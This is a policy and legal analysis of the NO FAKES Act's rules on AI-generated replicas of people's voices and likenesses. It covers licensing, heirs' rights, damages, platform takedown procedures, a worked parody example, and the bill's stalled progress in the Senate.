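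King's estate had stronger legal protection than most. In 1982, in a dispute over plastic busts of King, Georgia's supreme court recognized a right of publicity that survives death, even if the person never exploited it commercially. But asking OpenAI was much faster than going to court to find out whether that right covers a free video that a user makes with a company's software.

OpenAI arguably gave King's estate more than the NO FAKES Act would. Its pause stopped all new videos of King on Sora, including respectful ones and historical lessons, while the bill would exempt biography, scholarship and satire. A private company can block such videos because the First Amendment restricts only governments. But the families received no compensation for the videos already in circulation and had no say over other companies' tools, and OpenAI could have changed its policy again at any time.

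The bill would treat Sora both as a tool for making videos and as an app that shows them to the public. A company would not be liable merely for supplying a tool that can make replicas, unless the tool is mainly designed or marketed for making unauthorized replicas of particular people, or has little other commercial use. A general video generator meets none of these conditions, which may help explain why OpenAI supports the bill. But if an app also shows users' videos to the public, the company would have to respond to complaints about them.

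### Owning a face, and renting it out

The bill defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. The replica must appear in a recording, image, video or transmission in which the person did not actually perform, or in one where they did perform but the fundamental character of the performance was materially altered. The definition excludes authorized remixing and remastering.

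The bill's definition of a digital replica covers an actress's face on another woman's body, as in the videos of 2018, and the recording of Jay-Z's cloned voice reciting *Hamlet*. It leaves out Bette Midler's imitator, who was a human singer, and Samsung's robot in a wig, which was not realistic. It might also leave out a finished Reface clip, because Young might not be readily identifiable in it.

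The bill would make people liable for making a replica available to the public without consent, even if the use isn't commercial. A hobbyist who posts a replica for free could therefore be liable, but someone who makes one and keeps it private would not be.

The bill classifies the right as a property right and gives it to every human being, famous or not. Unlike the 2018 New York bill that Rothman criticized, the federal bill does not let a living person transfer the right, and the committee added language that rules out involuntary transfers through bankruptcy, liens, court orders and other legal process.

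A living person can still license the right, but the license must be in writing, describe the intended uses with reasonable precision and last no more than ten years. The bill as introduced allowed an adult's "authorized representative" to sign, but the text reported by the committee requires a living adult to sign personally. For a child, a license needs a judge's approval, can last at most five years and ends when the child turns eighteen.

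These limits only partly protect a young singer who would sign anything to get a record deal. She could still grant an exclusive ten-year license, which may cover most of her career, and the bill does not forbid her record company from asking for another ten years. The limits also do not apply to a license governed by a union contract that deals with digital replicas, so SAG-AFTRA and the studios can keep their own terms. A film made under a valid license can stay on sale after the license expires, in line with the license's terms.

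### Seventy years, in installments

The 2023 draft gave heirs rights to a person's voice and likeness for seventy years after death. The current bill gives them ten years, which they can renew five years at a time, up to seventy years after the death. To renew, they must show authorized public use of the voice or likeness during the previous two years and file a notice with the Copyright Office, which would publish a directory of the renewed rights.

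The committee made renewal much easier for entertainers. Active use now includes the continued commercial availability of a film or recording in which the person is readily identifiable. A movie star's heirs would only have to show that a film is on a streaming service and file the form on time. The family of a schoolteacher who never appeared in anything would normally lose the right after ten years. This difference makes sense if the purpose is to protect income, but the sponsors also say the right is about personal dignity, which both people had equally.

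The right would also cover people who died before the bill passes. If they had been dead for at least ten years by then, their heirs would have to register within ninety days of the law's effective date and show recent authorized use. James Dean's family could not register, because the seventy-year limit after his death passed in September 2025. Marilyn Monroe's rights could last until August 2032 and Martin Luther King Jr.'s until April 2038.

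Unlike New York's section 50-f, the bill does not require the dead person to have lived in a particular place, so Monroe's permanent home would not matter to a federal claim. Peter Cushing's estate has no right of publicity in England but could apparently claim one in the United States until 2064. The estate could not use that right against *Rogue One*'s original release, because the bill applies only to conduct after it becomes law.

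### What a violation would cost

An individual who violates the right owes $5,000 for each work that contains the replica, and a company that is not an online service owes $25,000. If the victim's actual damages plus the violator's profits come to more, the violator pays that instead. A judge can also order the violator to stop and can add punitive damages for willful conduct. A victim has three years to sue after she discovers, or should have discovered, the violation.

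The bill would let a record company sue over a clone of a singer under exclusive contract to it. Jay-Z's representatives would no longer need to claim, wrongly, that his voice was a copyrighted work.

An online service that makes a good-faith effort to follow the bill's complaint system owes at most $25,000 in damages per work, unless actual damages and profits are higher. A service that makes no such effort owes $5,000 for every display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work.

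Section 230 would not protect sites from claims under the bill, which would count as a law "pertaining to intellectual property," a category that Section 230 exempts. The federal appeals courts in California and Pennsylvania disagree about whether that exemption covers state publicity claims, and the bill would settle the question for the new federal right. An actress whose face appears in a pornographic video could then sue a site that ignored her complaint, wherever she lived.

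A site is not liable for users' videos until it receives a proper notice or a court order, or deliberately avoids receiving one. After receiving a notice or order, it must remove the material as soon as "technologically and practically feasible," a looser deadline than the 48 hours in the Take It Down Act. Sites devoted mainly to users' uploads must also remove later uploads of the same file, which they can find with a digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file. The bill imposes no general duty to search for replicas.

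The bill would also make it easier to identify an anonymous poster. The person in the replica could file the notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn statement with a federal court clerk, who would issue the subpoena if the papers were in order. This could have helped the woman whose tormentor supplied 491 photographs of her, if the site still had his details. But the bill omits the early review of evidence that many courts now require, so satirists could be identified as easily as harassers.

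### One joke, from complaint to court

Suppose a comedian films herself as a timid bank clerk who gradually loses her temper over a missing pen. She swaps in Nicolas Cage's face because the joke is about the explosive characters he plays. The words "AI parody, not Nicolas Cage" stay on screen throughout, and she posts the clip on YouTube for free.

Cage's lawyer sends YouTube a notice, which can be signed electronically. It must identify Cage and the video, and state a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorized and that no exception applies. The lawyer must also swear that he has Cage's authority. If the lawyer never considers whether the clip is a parody, that counts as a knowing misrepresentation under the bill, and he could owe $25,000. This is a much stronger deterrent than copyright claimants face in practice, though the comedian would need to find out what the lawyer had considered.

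YouTube could decide that the clip is a parody and leave it up. If a court disagreed, YouTube would owe damages and might have trouble arguing that it had followed the removal procedure in good faith. The bill limits the award to actual damages when a service reasonably but wrongly believes that a clip is not a digital replica. That limit does not apply when a service knows that the clip is a replica but reasonably believes that it is a parody. YouTube's lawyers would therefore almost certainly advise removing the clip.

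The comedian can send a counter-notice. She must sign it by hand in front of a notary, give her address, telephone number and email address, and agree that a federal court can hear the case. She must also swear that the removal was a mistake and briefly explain which exception covers her. A false counter-notice carries the same $25,000 penalty as a false complaint. Cage's side did not have to use a notary or swear that the video was unlawful when it filed its complaint.

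Donaldson (2026) writes in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* that the platform then restores the material if nobody sues within 14 days. The bill's wording is weaker. It sets out what happens if the platform "opts to replace" the video, but does not require the platform to replace it. If YouTube does choose to restore the clip, it must send Cage's lawyer a copy of the counter-notice and wait at least 14 days, with no maximum. YouTube keeps its protection if it follows these steps, so restoring the clip would be safe, but it has little reason to handle the paperwork for one bank clerk. If Cage sues, YouTube must take the clip down again.

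Under the bill, telling the audience that a replica is unauthorized or AI-generated is not a defense. The comedian's label therefore would not protect her in court, and she would need one of the exceptions.

The news exception would not cover her, though it would let a television program about the dispute show the clip, since the replica would be the subject of the program's report. The documentary exception does not apply because she uses Cage's face for a fictional clerk rather than portraying him as himself. His face is on screen for the whole clip, so the use is not "fleeting or negligible" either.

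The remaining exception requires her to have used the replica for "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody" in a way "consistent with the public interest." Her clip makes fun of Cage's acting, so it should qualify as parody. The exception also covers satire, so she would avoid the distinction between parody and satire that troubled the artists in the Kim Kardashian case. But the bill defines none of these terms, and judges would have to decide what "bona fide" and "the public interest" add. If the only joke were that Cage's face looks odd on a bank clerk, and many harmless face-swaps in 2018 were about that simple, she would have a harder time showing that the exception applies.

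Her label could still be useful evidence that she meant the clip as a joke, though it would not excuse the clip by itself. California's AB 2839, the election law in Christopher Kohls's case, took nearly the opposite approach, allowing a realistic parody only if it carried a notice. The NO FAKES Act does not require comedians to label their jokes, so it avoids one of that law's constitutional problems.

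If the comedian loses, she owes $5,000 and Cage's legal fees, which would be far larger. If she wins, she recovers her own fees only if the judge finds that Cage did not sue in good faith. California's statute makes the losing side pay the winner's legal fees, whichever side that is, and the state's anti-SLAPP procedure lets speakers seek early dismissal. But in Paris Hilton's case against Hallmark, the Ninth Circuit held that a defendant cannot use an anti-SLAPP motion against a federal claim.

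She could also delete the clip as soon as she hears from the lawyer. The bill excuses an individual who promptly removes a replica after learning of a violation. This clearly helps a fan who reposted the clip without knowing that Cage had not agreed, but it may not help her, since she knew from the start.

### A national rule with many exceptions

The sponsors present the bill as a single national standard. It would override state claims that protect a person's voice and likeness from digital replicas in expressive works, such as films and songs. But it would leave in place state replica laws that existed on January 2, 2025, later state laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, and older state claims against the makers of tools for creating replicas.

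As Donaldson points out, the cutoff would preserve Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects voices and likenesses in Blackburn's home state. It would also preserve California's AB 1836, which covers digital replicas of dead people and took effect one day before the cutoff. For films, the bill would probably override New York's amendment ending its disclaimer rule for dead performers, because that amendment became law in December 2025, after the cutoff. A court would have to decide whether the 2020 version, with its disclaimer rule, would then apply again. In the meantime, heirs would have the federal right, which a disclaimer in the credits does not defeat.

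A studio planning a film with a digital actor would therefore still have to check the older state laws, but not the new ones.

### Consent against caution

Coons said after the committee vote that "everyone deserves the right to own and protect their voice and likeness," whether they are Taylor Swift or an eighth grader in Wilmington. Blackburn emphasized scammers and online predators. Fuster (2026) reported in *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* that the union published an open letter supporting the bill, with more than 16,000 signatures.

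Supporters' best argument concerns free videos that are labeled as fake. Publicity and defamation law barely reach these videos, and Section 230 lets websites host them. The bill would close all three gaps. The Take It Down Act and state laws already provide some protection against sexual videos, but an ordinary person whose cloned voice appears in a humiliating, nonsexual video often has no comparable protection.

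The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) have criticized the bill on free-speech grounds, and its text leaves it open to that criticism. A plaintiff does not have to show that anyone was deceived, that the defendant made money or that the replica did any harm. The judge who struck down AB 2839 objected that it punished altered videos without requiring a definite injury. Supporters would answer that the NO FAKES Act protects property, like the right Hugo Zacchini asserted in his cannonball act, and that a landowner does not have to prove harm to remove a trespasser. But unlike the Zacchini broadcast, most replicas do not take anyone's performance, and people also need to use a person's face when they talk about that person.

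Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that Amy Bos, vice president of the technology trade group NetChoice, said the bill would encourage platforms to "aggressively over-remove lawful content." She also called the counter-notice system unworkable and complained that the bill does not create a uniform national standard. YouTube and TikTok, however, support the bill.

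The example of the bank clerk suggests that Bos is right about removal. The exceptions are a reasonable guide for judges, but most disputes would never reach a judge. A platform employee would decide whether a joke stays online, and would have a strong incentive to remove it. A few changes would help without weakening the claim against harassers. Congress could require platforms to restore a video after a valid counter-notice if nobody sues, drop the notary requirement, and extend the protection for reasonable mistakes to platforms that reasonably believe an exception applies. Awarding legal fees to any speaker who wins would also help, although it would make suing riskier for victims with little money.

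### One senator's objection

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote on June 18, 2026. It first adopted an amendment that protects people whose computer-made character happens to look or sound like a real person they had never heard of. The protection does not apply if the real person is publicly known and has a commercially valuable voice or likeness. Another change keeps material that players create or customize in a video game from counting as user uploads.

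Three Republican senators on the committee (Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt) and one Democrat (Alex Padilla) raised concerns, mostly about speech. Lee worried that the bill might "inadvertently chill free speech." Padilla thought it had improved substantially but wanted better-tailored duties for streaming services, game developers and smaller platforms. The House Judiciary Committee had not yet taken up the companion bill.

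On September 30, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected, saying the bill was not ready and asking whether it might cover the AI videos that President Trump shares on social media, or satire from sites like *The Onion*, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing Politico. Cruz told Blackburn, "I am happy to work with you," but did not withdraw his objection. Coons replied that the bill had been through hearings and committee votes and was the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is."

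*The Onion* is the easier of Cruz's examples, since a realistic fake interview on a site famous for satire fits the exception very well. The president's videos are harder to classify. Some are plainly jokes about opponents, but a realistic clip of an opponent confessing to something might seem like satire to his supporters and a forgery to everyone else. A platform could not resolve that disagreement from the term "bona fide" alone.

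Politics also played a part. Blackburn had been negotiating with the White House over a larger package that would combine the NO FAKES Act with child-safety rules and limits on state AI laws. Raw Story reports that Cruz, who had backed the NO FAKES Act in committee, told Trump over the summer that the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate. Cruz and Blackburn had already fallen out in 2025 over a proposal to stop states from regulating AI.

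If a senator objects, the Senate's leaders can still schedule an ordinary vote on the bill, but they would have to give it floor time and, if opponents kept resisting, find sixty votes to end debate. If this Congress ends in January 2027 without passing the bill, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
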